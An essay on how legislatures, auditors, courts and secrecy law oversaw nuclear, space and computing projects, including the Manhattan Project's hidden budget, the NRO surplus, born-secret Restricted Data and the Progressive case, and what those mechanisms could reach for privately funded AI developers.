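# Public accountability for powerful technologies: how nuclear, space and computing projects were overseen, and what carries over to private AI

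## The projects, their overseers and the meaning of accountability

Public accountability for a powerful technology is the set of arrangements that legislatures, auditors, regulators, courts and citizens use to make its builders answer for what they do. From the 1940s to the 1970s, the United States government built or paid for atomic bombs, reactors, Moon rockets, spy satellites and some of the first large computer systems. It oversaw them, sometimes well and sometimes badly, through secrecy rules, budget votes, congressional committees, audits, licenses and inquiries after accidents. Private companies now lead the development of artificial intelligence (AI), and some people in the industry want to borrow from the older arrangements. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

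Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering for the research organization RAND, and found no perfect analogue. He concluded that a structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire, and depends on physical assets that someone can monitor. The looser model of the Internet may suit AI that poses little risk. Comparing whole regimes doesn't show what a particular committee, auditor or licensing board could find out and do. A regime that fits AI badly as a whole might still contain one mechanism that fits it well, so it makes sense to test the mechanisms separately, which requires a fairly strict definition of accountability.

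### What counts as accountability

Politicians often use the word "accountability" but rarely define it. Bovens (2006), in *Analysing and Assessing Public Accountability*, cites a scan of bills before the US Congress in which the word appeared in 50 to 70 titles in every two-year term, though most of those bills hardly used it again.

Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, wanted to define accountability so that researchers could check whether it was present. The 2007 journal version of his paper *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organization, and the forum can be a superior, a minister, a court, an audit office, a parliament or even a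 journalist.

Scholars disagree about whether the last element, consequences, is necessary. Some would call it accountability when an actor reports to a forum and the forum debates the report. Bovens thinks there must also be the possibility of a sanction, even if nobody ever imposes one, to distinguish being held to account from providing information without commitment. He writes "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because an ombudsman often has no formal power to punish but can still obtain redress. On his wording, having to explain oneself in front of television cameras may be enough. This definition is so broad that an executive who sits through a hostile hearing and then carries on as before has faced a consequence.

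A public report becomes part of an accountability relation only if a specific forum takes it up and can question its author, so publishing information does not by itself meet the definition. Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control. Orders, laws and financial incentives steer conduct in advance, without requiring anyone to explain anything to a forum. This somewhat complicates a study of technology projects, because budgets and licenses, two of the strongest tools that governments used, work largely in advance. But both usually come with a procedure in which the applicant must justify itself, and Bovens counts a forum's power to authorize, block or amend a decision among the possible consequences. A budget or license hearing can therefore qualify, but a subsidy or ban with no such procedure would not.

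The word "public" adds another condition. Bovens (2006) takes it to mean, first of all, openness, so that the actor gives its account where citizens can follow it. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime program to build an atomic bomb, had oversight without this openness. According to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), General Leslie Groves ran the project from September 1942 under a Military Policy Committee with one representative each from the Army, the Navy and the government's wartime science office. In November 1942 the committee cancelled the centrifuge, one of the competing methods of separating uranium, on the recommendation of Groves and the chemist James Conant. Groves was thus an actor answering to a forum that could question him and redirect his work. Yet many of the project's own workers learned what they had been making only when the radio reported the bombing of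 Hiroshima.

The example also shows a gap in the definition, which does not require the forum to be independent. Every member of that committee wanted the bomb as soon as possible. A forum that shares the actor's goal can be good at noticing delay and waste but poor at asking whether the project should go ahead, or how much risk to people nearby is acceptable.

Four questions follow from all this, and one can put them to any mechanism of oversight:

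1. What does the overseer learn? This comes from the actor's duty to explain. It covers what the actor must disclose, how soon, and whether the overseer can go and look for itself.
2. Can it judge what it learns? Bovens asks only that a forum be able to pass judgment. A committee can have that right and lack anyone who understands a reactor design, so the question here extends to competence.
3. Can it compel a change? This is deliberately harsher than "may face consequences". Embarrassment counts for something, but the test is whether the overseer can stop, delay or alter the work when the actor would rather continue.
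4. What does the public see? A secret committee can do well on the other three questions and leave citizens with no means of judging either the project or the committee.

An overseer's ability to learn about a project often differs from its power to compel changes. Bovens observes that audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them. They depend on a parliament to put pressure on a minister, who then puts pressure on the agency, an arrangement he calls diagonal accountability. Such an auditor may be able to learn a lot but compel almost nothing, unless a legislature supports it and cares about what it finds.

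### The powers of overseers

Congress normally acts twice before a federal program spends money. An authorization is a law that creates or continues an agency or program, sets out its duties, and may specify an amount of funding. An appropriation then provides the legal authority to commit money and draw on the Treasury. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Authorization-Appropriations Process* (2012), committees responsible for particular subjects, such as the House Committee on Armed Services, write authorizations, and the Appropriations Committees of the two chambers write the spending bills.

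The Constitution gives Congress its power over appropriations, but the requirement that authorization come first rests on House and Senate rules. Those rules are enforced only if a member objects, and a chamber can waive them. If an appropriation without an authorization becomes law anyway, the agency can usually spend all of it. The appropriators therefore have more control over an agency than the authorizing committee does, although that committee tends to know more about the agency's work. When the two work together, an agency that depends on annual appropriations has to justify itself every year to people who can refuse its request. Some spending doesn't go through this annual process because the authorizing law itself provides the money. In 2012 that was about 55 percent of all federal spending, most of it for benefit programs and very little for rockets or weapons.

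Auditors examine spending after the money has gone out. In 1921 Congress moved this work from the Treasury to a new agency outside the executive branch, the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO). According to GAO's *What's in a Name?* (2014), its staff at first mostly reviewed vouchers and receipts, and over the decades they also began to evaluate whole programs. The change bears on the second of the four questions, because someone checking vouchers can catch a false invoice but not a technical fault, such as a leak in a rocket stage built within budget.

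The 1921 reform was meant to make GAO independent of the executive, and the rules for choosing its head, the Comptroller General, protect that independence. According to the Congressional Research Service (2007), a commission of legislators from both parties and both chambers recommends candidates, and the President appoints one with the Senate's consent for a single 15-year term. Because Comptrollers General cannot be reappointed, they have little reason to please a President. The law's definitions, in GAO's *Budget and Accounting Act, 1921* (1921), specify who must open their records to GAO, namely executive departments, independent commissions, boards, bureaus and other government establishments. They do not mention companies, so an auditor needs some other basis, usually a government contract, to see a company's records.

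Britain divides the work between an auditor and a parliamentary committee. The Comptroller and Auditor General, whose office took its modern form in 1866, audits government departments and reports to the House of Commons. The Public Accounts Committee, set up by the Commons in 1861 and by convention chaired by a member of the opposition, takes those reports and questions the senior civil servant accountable for the money. The auditor brings expertise and the committee brings political pressure, which makes this a nearly pure example of the diagonal arrangement. Their brief is narrower than that of Congress. They examine whether a department spent money lawfully and got value for it, and since 1983 statute has expressly barred the auditor from questioning the merits of a policy's objectives. A department that chose the wrong reactor could therefore still be judged fairly well if it bought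 the reactor efficiently.

A subpoena is an order to testify or produce documents. Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025), a law firm's guide for possible targets, quotes the current House rules, which let committees demand "such books, records, correspondence, memoranda, papers, and documents" as they consider necessary. Senate committees have a similar power. Garvey (2021), testifying to Congress as one of its own legal analysts, cited the Supreme Court's view that Congress cannot get what it needs without some means of compulsion. In practice, committees negotiate first and use subpoenas when talks fail.

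A congressional committee can subpoena private companies and private citizens as well as officials, provided that it has jurisdiction over the subject and a legislative purpose. But the chair and the majority control this power, so a minority member who suspects something can only ask for voluntary cooperation and use a few rights at hearings, such as five minutes to question each witness in the House. The committee also depends on others to enforce a subpoena when a witness refuses. A criminal contempt case needs a prosecutor from the executive branch, and a civil suit can outlast the Congress that started it.

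Classification works against most of these powers. It restricts information to people with official clearance, which limits which forums can hear an account. Legislators may get a secret briefing but be unable to show the documents to an outside engineer who could explain them. American nuclear law went further than ordinary secrecy with a category called Restricted Data, which treats certain information as secret from the moment it exists, including information produced by private inventors who have never worked for the government.

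A licensed activity cannot lawfully begin until an agency has approved it, so the overseer does not have the usual task of discovering a problem and then arguing for a halt. The applicant has to supply the evidence, and the agency can attach conditions, inspect, and later suspend or withdraw its permission. On paper, licensing is the best way to compel change, and it works on private property. But it requires a legislature that has already passed a law and an agency whose staff can tell a good application from a bad one.

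### The projects and who owned them

Five undertakings supply much of the historical evidence:

- The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs. The US Army took charge in 1942 and ran it until the end of 1946, with federal money. Gosling puts the spending at approximately $2.2 billion by the end of the war.
- The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a board of five civilians, took over on January 1, 1947, and inherited what was by law a government monopoly of atomic research and development. It lasted until 1975, and for most of that time it answered to a dedicated committee of Congress, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.
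- Apollo, which ran from 1961 to 1972, landed astronauts on the Moon. The civilian space agency NASA directed it and Congress paid for it through open annual appropriations.
- The first American reconnaissance satellites, in a program named CORONA, returned film from orbit between 1960 and 1972. The Central Intelligence Agency and the Air Force ran the program together, on public money, and the government acknowledged it only in 1995.
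- SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was a network of very large computers that combined radar signals to track approaching bombers. The Air Force paid for it and operated it from 1958 into the early 1980s. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the design and IBM built the computers.

Private companies did much of the work on all five projects. Groves, for example, had to persuade the chemical firm DuPont, whose managers at first resisted, to design and build plants for plutonium. Private AI differs in who pays for the work and who owns the result. When dozens of firms work on a project, outsiders struggle to work out who did what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Because the government was paying for these projects, Congress could get around this by calling the head of one agency, who answered for everyone the agency had hired.

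No such official exists for AI. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time) owns its models and pays for most of its work with very large sums from investors and customers. Bovens describes democracy as a chain in which voters delegate power to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to civil servants, while accountability runs in the opposite direction. A company that raises its own capital is outside this chain, and Congress cannot threaten to cut its budget because Congress does not provide it.

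Whether a private frontier AI developer owes the public an account depends on what "public" means. Bovens extends public accountability to private bodies that exercise public privileges or receive public funding. Under that test, a developer must answer for its government contracts and little else. But he also describes public accountability as an account of matters of public interest, given so that citizens can judge. Under this looser test, the source of the money hardly matters.

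One argument for the narrow reading of accountability is that a private firm has taken no authority from voters and already answers to shareholders, customers and courts. Another is that if a legislature could demand explanations about any product it found interesting, its power would have few natural limits. The looser reading is based on who bears the risk. People who live downwind of a reactor are exposed to the same accident whether a ministry or a utility owns it, and none of them signed a contract with the owner. For technologies that can do serious harm to people who never agreed to the risk, the looser reading seems better. It establishes that the public has a claim, but it doesn't settle which of the older powers could enforce that claim.

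Subpoenas, secrecy law, export controls and licenses can reach private projects, while budget votes and GAO audits mostly cover only public spending. The most useful historical cases for AI are therefore probably those in which the government tried to oversee something it did not own and had mostly not paid for. Private utilities owned power reactors after Congress rewrote atomic law in 1954, private researchers published on cryptography in the 1970s against the wishes of an intelligence agency, and companies later launched their own rockets. Apollo is more famous but probably less useful as a comparison, because it was almost entirely a public project.

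## Secret budgets for projects that legislatures could not see

A legislature can end a project by refusing to fund it, but only if its members know what the money is for. Governments have avoided this check by using black budgets, public spending whose amount or purpose they keep out of the published accounts. Congress funded the first atomic bombs, but almost none of its members knew that it had.

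### Paying for the bomb

Gosling reports that President Franklin Roosevelt worried about finding the funds when he first heard the case for uranium research in October 1939. He seemed less worried two years later. According to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018), at a meeting on October 9, 1941, he asked Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime science office, to find out what a bomb would cost, and indicated that he would find the money.

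The sums were small at first. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account the government released in August 1945, describes a December 1941 policy meeting where the estimate for pilot plants was four or five million dollars. The director of the Budget Bureau attended, so the President's budget office knew about the project early on. A year later, Bush (1942), in *Present Status and Future Program*, recommended that the President include at least $315 million for the project in his estimates to Congress early in 1943. By February 1945 the War Department had spent $1.2 billion, and the National Constitution Center puts the project's total cost at an estimated $2 billion.

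These figures measure different things, since a pilot plant is much cheaper than a factory, so the increase is not simply an overrun. Part of the growth was deliberate. In December 1942 the project's leaders decided to build three major plants at once because they thought at least one of the methods of making bomb material would fail. An informed committee of Congress might well have agreed, but the leaders of Congress did not hear about the bomb until more than a year later.

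The clearest contemporary account of where the money came from is the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, which Under Secretary Robert Patterson wrote to his superior, Henry Stimson, on February 25, 1945. Patterson explained that the money came from appropriations to the Army Corps of Engineers and from an account called "Expediting Production", which he supervised himself. Congress had voted for both as part of the general war effort.

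This method had the advantage that nobody had to invent a fictitious program, since the Engineers really were building something and the War Department really did want it produced quickly. Congress usually authorizes a program by law before appropriating money for it, but it had passed no law authorizing or limiting an atomic bomb program. It did appropriate the money, though most members who voted had no idea what they were approving.

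In 1944 the War Department needed a much larger sum, and Stimson decided to tell a few leaders of Congress. The *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson describes the meetings in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, a 2024 interview. Stimson and Bush met the House leaders in February and brought General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, who was very highly regarded in Congress. Marshall could not attend the later meeting with senators, which greatly disappointed Stimson. One senator was invited by telephone an hour beforehand and instructed not to tell even his staff where he was going.

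The officials asked the leaders to hide the money and discourage questions about it. Congress then approved $800 million under a budget line called "expediting production". Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found no real discussion of what was in the bill, although one senator objected to a provision that he thought had nothing to do with military spending. In the committee hearings, members argued about topics such as cadet training and the ratio of officers to maintenance staff in the air force, but did not ask about the line that contained the money for the bomb.

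Barton Bernstein, an emeritus professor at Stanford who has written extensively on nuclear history, argued that Edmondson's original article contained errors and mostly repeated what historians had long known. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024) quotes his criticism at length and agrees with it. Patterson's memorandum also suggests a correction to Edmondson's account of the 1944 request, which she describes as a change of method, made because officials could no longer rely on taking money from other accounts. In 1945, Patterson was still describing a mixture of Engineers' money and production money, and he had just asked a House subcommittee for permission to transfer other War Department funds into the production account. The $800 million was probably a very large addition to the old arrangement, which continued.

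### How many legislators knew

The introduction to the Statecraft interview puts the number of legislators who knew at eight. Edmondson herself says "seven or eight" at one point and seven at another. The best evidence is a memorandum to Stimson of April 23, 1945, by General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. Groves (1945), in *Atomic Fission Bombs*, names the members whom Roosevelt had allowed officials to inform of the project's general purposes:

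- in the Senate, Alben Barkley, Elmer Thomas, Styles Bridges and Wallace White
- in the House, Speaker Sam Rayburn, Majority Leader John McCormack and Minority Leader Joseph Martin.

That makes seven, which is the figure to use unless someone can name an eighth. Groves was responsible for the project's secrecy and was writing to the man who had given the briefings, so he had good reason to get the list right.

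But the number who knew depends on what counts as knowing. Patterson wrote that he and Marshall had told the House subcommittee on military appropriations about the project "in a general way", in closed sessions and off the record. In February 1945 he told the House subcommittee that handled requests for extra money that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far. He then declined to answer several of its questions, and it did not object. So more than seven legislators knew that the Army was spending a huge amount on something secret. But the seven may not all have understood what they had been told. Thomas wrote in his memoirs that he had never heard of fission before the briefing, and Rayburn had never heard of Bush.

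### Two legislators who asked

The War Department could hide the money much more easily than the construction sites. The Tennessee reservation covered about 59,000 acres, and roughly 78,000 people lived in Oak Ridge and the adjacent camps. The plutonium works at Hanford, near Pasco, Washington, occupied some 430,000 acres. Patterson put the workforce at 120,000 and noted that constituents were telling members of Congress stories about waste and expensive housing. He described a "growing restlessness and impatience" among members who could find out nothing officially.

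Senator Harry Truman led a committee that looked for waste in war spending. In 1943 it began asking about the Manhattan Project, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to leave it alone. Truman agreed. Robert Patterson, Stimson's under secretary, recalled that the committee had also once decided to visit the site at Pasco, and that the War Department refused. Truman could not tell whether Stimson was protecting a vital secret or a badly managed building site, so he had to rely on Stimson's word. He learned the truth in April 1945, after Roosevelt died and he became President.

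Representative Albert Engel of Michigan, a Republican on the House subcommittee for military appropriations, was harder to put off. He traveled to Army sites at his own expense to look for waste. Early in 1944 he insisted on visiting the project, but Patterson talked him out of it. On February 23, 1945, he tried again with a letter to Stimson. According to Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, which summarizes the letter, Engel had heard rumors that scientists had sold the President on "breaking down the atom" and that a barrel of the result would destroy Berlin and keep it burning for a year. He found these stories far-fetched, and he threatened to attack the project's budget and air the rumors in public unless somebody told him what was going on.

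Patterson went to see Engel the next day with Groves and two friendlier Republicans, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth. By his own account, Patterson told them that he did not know the nature of the project. If that was true, the official who supervised one of its two main accounts could not have explained to Congress what the money was buying. Instead, he said that Bush supported the work, that some of the country's most capable companies were doing it, and that Groves gave it all his time. Engel replied that he had a duty to find out why the War Department was spending public money, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

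Taber and Wigglesworth proposed a compromise in which Patterson could show Engel roughly how much had been spent on land, roads, housing and industrial facilities. Stimson had to decide by Tuesday night, because the House was due to debate the subcommittee's report on Wednesday. Patterson recommended showing Engel the figures, which he thought would satisfy him "for the time being". He also suggested that congressional leaders choose two senators and two representatives, all exceptionally discreet, to tour the main sites.

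Wellerstein concludes that Stimson kept Engel out of the secret and that Engel eventually went along. Engel was not told the nature of the weapon, but he did get to visit Oak Ridge. Roosevelt approved the trip for him and a handful of other congressmen but died before it took place. Truman approved it again, and the group went that spring. Groves later wrote that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money. Edmondson, who found no record of what Engel thought, advises treating some of Groves's claims skeptically.

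Engel's limited success came from the threat of an open debate on a fixed date. He had no realistic chance of winning a wartime vote against the War Department, but he could talk about the project on the floor of the House, and the department was willing to give up some information to prevent that. A congressman who knew what a house or a road should cost could use a list of housing costs to spot extravagance, but not to work out whether the Army needed three ways of making bomb material. By the time Engel toured Oak Ridge, the expensive decisions were more than two years old, and construction at Hanford was essentially complete.

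### The practice after the war

In his book *Blank Check*, the journalist Tim Weiner treats the "expediting production" money as the first black budget. Steven Aftergood, who studied government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, similarly counts hidden budgets and minimal notification to Congress among the practices that later secret programs took from the Manhattan Project (*WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, Aftergood, 2014). The historian Garry Wills goes further in a book that traces the growth of presidential power in general to the bomb. Aftergood (2010), in *Bomb Power and the Roots of Government Secrecy*, calls the book provocative but finds its thesis "not always clear or consistent". The narrower claim about budgets is easier to defend because Congress gave the practice a legal basis in the Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949, which let the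 CIA receive money from other agencies' appropriations and spend some of it on the director's signature alone.

Secret funding later became routine, as it did for the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO). The Defense Department and the CIA set up the office in 1961 to run the country's spy satellites, including CORONA. The government did not admit that it existed until September 1992, and for three decades much of its money was in the Air Force's budget. By then, oversight was considerably better than in 1944, because both chambers of Congress had created permanent intelligence committees in the 1970s, with cleared staff who reviewed the secret budgets every year.

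The committees still missed things. In August 1994 leading members of the Senate committee complained publicly that the NRO was building a headquarters near Dulles Airport, outside Washington, for more than $300 million, and had never given them a clear account of the cost. The office had put the money in its general budget instead of listing the building as a separate construction project. A joint review by the Pentagon and the CIA found no intention to mislead Congress but criticized how the office had presented the costs. President Bill Clinton declassified the building. In October Congress required intelligence agencies to list all but their smallest construction projects separately in their budget requests.

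A much larger sum came to light the following year, when the NRO was found to be holding more than $1 billion in unspent appropriations. Neither Congress nor the office's superiors had known how much it held. Further checks in 1996 raised the figure to nearly $4 billion. Satellites take years to build, so the office could carry money over between years. Its programs asked for funds well before they needed them, and some satellites lasted longer than planned, which delayed the cost of replacing them. Each program kept its own reserves, and nobody had a reliable total.

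In February 1996 the Secretary of Defense and the director of the CIA removed the NRO's director and deputy director. Congress and the Pentagon moved part of the surplus to other purposes. These consequences were more severe than any the managers of the Manhattan Project faced, but they came after years in which the office had asked for new money and the committees had approved it. The surplus had nothing to do with protecting satellite technology. An ordinary statement of balances would have revealed it, but the secrecy around the office made it easier for everyone to do without one.

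### Two British bombs

British ministers hid their nuclear spending from Parliament more easily, because a British government normally controls the House of Commons and can expect it to approve the estimates. In January 1947 a small group of ministers under Clement Attlee decided to build an atomic bomb without consulting the full cabinet. The Commons heard about it in May 1948, when the defence minister mentioned atomic weapons briefly in answer to a question, without giving a cost. The money went through the Ministry of Supply's estimates, under headings that did not reveal its purpose. Winston Churchill had led the opposition for six years, but when he returned as prime minister in October 1951 he was surprised to find that Attlee's government had spent nearly £100 million on the bomb. In Washington, by contrast, three of the seven legislators on Groves's list belonged to the opposition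 party.

Chevaline was a program to modify the warheads of Britain's Polaris submarine missiles, and to add decoys, so that they could get past the defenses around Moscow. Work began in the early 1970s and continued under Conservative and Labour governments. Parliament approved the defence estimates each year without seeing Chevaline in them. In January 1980 Francis Pym, the defence secretary, told the Commons about the program and put its cost at about £1 billion, up from an estimate of around £175 million in 1972. High inflation accounts for a good part of the increase, but the cost also rose steeply in real terms.

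The Public Accounts Committee examined Chevaline in 1982, when the new warheads entered service, and criticized the Ministry of Defence for keeping the program's rising cost from Parliament for so long. The money had mostly been spent by then, and the committee could not save any of it. The ministry then started giving the committee a regular statement on its largest projects, which made later programs somewhat harder to hide. Keeping the decoys secret did not require hiding the total cost from MPs. If they had been given a figure in, say, 1976, they could have asked why it kept rising, and the Soviet Union would have learned very little from it about how to stop a missile.

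### How good is the wartime defense?

The case for hiding the Manhattan Project's budget is fairly strong. The United States was at war, and its leaders feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Stimson did tell leaders of both parties in both chambers, and they could have refused him. Telling all of Congress would also have been risky. Rayburn later recalled seeing one of the briefed members talking to a reporter and looking guilty. Rayburn told the reporter that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter didn't. With several hundred more members in the secret, appeals like this would probably have failed sooner or later.

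Secrecy also kept less from foreign governments than its defense implies. Aftergood cites the project's official history, in which security officers recorded more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorized people, most of them apparently by accident. In his April memorandum, Groves told Stimson that the Soviet Union had been spying on the project since early 1943. According to the National Constitution Center, the Soviets already knew about the program when Truman told Stalin about a powerful new weapon in July 1945. Five months earlier, Engel, who had a constitutional role in funding the program, was still collecting rumors about it.

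Wellerstein argues that project leaders also kept Congress out because they feared it would cut the money or force a public debate. Congress could have stopped the project that way, whereas German knowledge of it probably couldn't have. The leaders may have been right that a debate would have damaged the war effort, but their secrecy was partly a defense against Congress's power over the budget. Anyone who runs a controversial program in peacetime has the same motive for secrecy.

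Hiding the budget also hid decisions that had little to do with cost. Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt promised Churchill that neither country would use the bomb against a third without the other's consent. In June 1944 the two leaders set up a trust to buy uranium and similar materials abroad, with each government providing half of the $25 million. Groves assured Stimson that a careful study of the Constitution had established the President's power to do this, but he did not claim that Congress had been asked. An open request for the money would have given members of Congress a chance to question the terms.

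Open projects overrun too, and nobody can know what Chevaline would have cost with an informed Parliament, so secrecy can't be blamed for all the cost growth. The stronger complaint is that in each of these cases most legislators learned what they were paying for after the main commitments had been made, when stopping would have saved relatively little. Briefing a few leaders early is better, but they need technical help and regular figures that they can compare with the previous year's. The seven in 1944 got an impressive presentation and a request not to ask questions. War may justify that for a year or two, but it is a poor justification for a satellite office after the Cold War or for a warhead program that ran through most of the 1970s.

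### What a budget vote can reach in AI

US Energy Secretary Chris Wright has called for a "Manhattan Project 2" to secure American predominance in AI, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project 2 is launched*. If the government owned and paid for such a program, Congress would have most of its traditional powers over it. The same is true of the AI systems that the armed forces and intelligence agencies build or buy. But an agency could put a large AI project under a broad heading such as computing or modernization, and most members would have no more reason to notice it than their predecessors had to notice "expediting production".

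Congress could model a rule for AI on the one it adopted after the dispute over the NRO's headquarters. Any federal AI project above a certain cost would need its own line in the budget, in a classified annex if necessary, with a report on unspent balances. Cleared committee members would then know that the project existed and how fast it was growing, but they would still need people who could tell them whether the work was any good.

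None of this covers a model that a company trains with its investors' money. Its executives could brief a few congressional leaders in private, much as Stimson did, and the leaders might learn a good deal. But Stimson was asking for $800 million, which the leaders could have refused, while the executives would not need a vote to fund their work. If a federal laboratory lent the company computers or staff, Congress could question that help and withdraw it, but the company could continue with its own money.

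## Classification of nuclear information and what it concealed

After the United States dropped the atomic bomb, it had little reason to hide that it had funded the weapon's development. But it kept the technology secret, and in 1946 Congress turned the Army's wartime rules into permanent law.

### Secret from the moment it exists

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the category of Restricted Data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material such as plutonium, and using that material to generate power, except data that the AEC decided it could publish without harming national security. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the first draft of the bill left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Its drafters had trouble separating the two, and news of Soviet spying made Congress more cautious,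 so the final version covered nearly everything.

Ordinary classification rests on a presidential order. An authorized official decides that information the government owns or controls meets the criteria for secrecy, and marks it. Restricted Data needs no such decision, which is why people call it "born secret" or "born classified". Officials can only decide whether to release it. Quist points out that a private person without a clearance could create Restricted Data and then not be allowed to possess it.

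In practice, officials have to notice private work before they can control it. Under rules from 1998, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must personally decide, in writing, that privately generated information is Restricted Data. The first such decision, in June 2001, concerned a laser method of separating isotopes.

The 1946 law also controlled who could see the data. Contractors had to promise in writing not to give anyone access until the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had investigated that person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the AEC had approved. Anyone who disclosed Restricted Data with reason to believe that it would help a foreign nation faced up to ten years in prison. If the person intended to injure the United States, a jury could recommend the death penalty.

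By 1954 Congress wanted a private nuclear power industry, and these rules proved too strict for it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept almost the same definition of Restricted Data but let the AEC release anything that posed no "undue risk", which was an easier test to meet. The AEC also began to issue a limited "L" clearance alongside the full "Q" clearance, and it gave companies permits to see data useful to their business. The current U.S. Code also lets officials return some weapons-design information to the Restricted Data category.

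For most of this period, an outside engineer who wanted to check the AEC's work needed the AEC's approval to see the evidence.

### Patents and secrecy orders

The 1946 law barred new patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, revoked existing ones, and promised their owners compensation. Anyone who made an invention useful for either purpose had to send the AEC a complete description, normally within 60 days, unless a patent application already contained one. This requirement probably did more for oversight than the patent ban, because it kept a public agency informed of what private inventors were doing. The public learned nothing from these reports. The board that settled inventors' compensation claims consisted of AEC employees, but inventors could appeal to a federal court.

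The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order inventors in any field to keep their inventions secret. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent. An order lasts for a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely.

At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in effect, according to patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' table *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The office had imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before, mostly at the request of the Navy and the Air Force. *Your patent sucks*, a video on patent law, puts the total for fiscal 2025 at 6,543, which is the most recent figure available but has weaker support than the official table.

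Most of these orders cover inventions that the government paid for (FAS, 2016). The orders that restrict private inventors, known as "John Doe" orders, are much rarer. There were 53 in fiscal 2007, 25 in 2023 and none in 2024. Aftergood (2007), in *Invention Secrecy Up Slightly in 2007*, called them a constitutional anomaly because they seem to infringe on private speech, though nobody had successfully challenged them in court. One couple sued after the government put two secrecy orders on their invention, a defense against heat-seeking missiles. The government lifted the orders and paid them $63,000 before a judge could rule on the constitutional question.

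The system does badly on most tests of accountability. A defense agency learns about the invention and can compel silence, but hardly anyone outside can judge whether the agency was right to do so. In its report on fiscal 2018, FAS noted that the government had not released its current criteria, so the public did not know how far the secrecy extended.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the government tried to enforce the born-secret rule against *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, that wanted to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, a freelance writer with no clearance, had read encyclopedias and textbooks, toured weapons plants with official permission, and interviewed scientists. The magazine meant the article to show that nuclear secrecy shut citizens out of the debate and protected very little.

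On February 27, 1979, the editors themselves sent a copy of the article to the Department of Energy, which had inherited the AEC's power over nuclear secrets, and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that a significant part was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

According to Judge Robert Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren (1979)), the magazine argued that its facts were already public. The government conceded that some were, but claimed that public facts could become a secret when combined. Hans Bethe, a leading nuclear physicist, swore in an affidavit that the article described the essential design of the weapon and that the public literature did not. In 1950, at the AEC's request, *Scientific American* had cut passages from Bethe's own article on the hydrogen bomb and destroyed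 3,000 already-printed copies.

Warren believed that the article could help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. He also saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. He relied mainly on what he called the "disparity of risk", since a court could later correct a mistaken ban on publication but nobody could undo a nuclear war. He suggested mediation by a panel with security clearances, and when that failed he issued a preliminary injunction, which to his knowledge was the first of its kind against a publication in American history.

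The disparity of risk is a worrying basis for censorship, because if the imagined disaster is bad enough, even a very small chance of it will outweigh any amount of free speech. A court therefore needs a good estimate of the probability, and Warren was poorly placed to make one. He had considered appointing independent experts but decided they would only add to the opinions on both sides. He ended up judging claims about bomb physics from written statements.

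The injunction lasted about six months. During that time, a researcher found a report with much of the same information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials had declassified it by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, worked out a version of the design and described it in a letter to a senator. A small Madison newspaper printed the letter on September 16, and the government dropped its case the next day because there was no longer a secret to protect. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dated October 1, is only a dismissal. The Progressive ran Morland's article as its cover story in November.

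No appeals court ever decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's ideas secret from birth, or whether a collection of public facts can become Restricted Data. Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for later decisions. Other judges may find it persuasive, but a trial judge's preliminary order does not bind them. According to Quist, the government has never sued any other private party for refusing to protect Restricted Data. Others complied when asked, including four companies that stopped their centrifuge research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s at the AEC's request. The born-secret rule has mostly depended on such cooperation.

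### The human radiation experiments

Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors working for the atomic program injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium. They wanted to learn how long the body retains it, so the program could set safe limits for its workers. In January 1994, President Bill Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate these injections and many other studies. It reported in October 1995 that the evidence suggested that, with one exception, the patients were not told they were in an experiment that would not benefit them.

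The committee also published an instruction from Colonel O. G. Haywood of the AEC, dated April 17, 1947. Haywood wanted no document released that referred to human experiments and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". He told staff to classify such documents as secret, but did not claim that a foreign power could use them.

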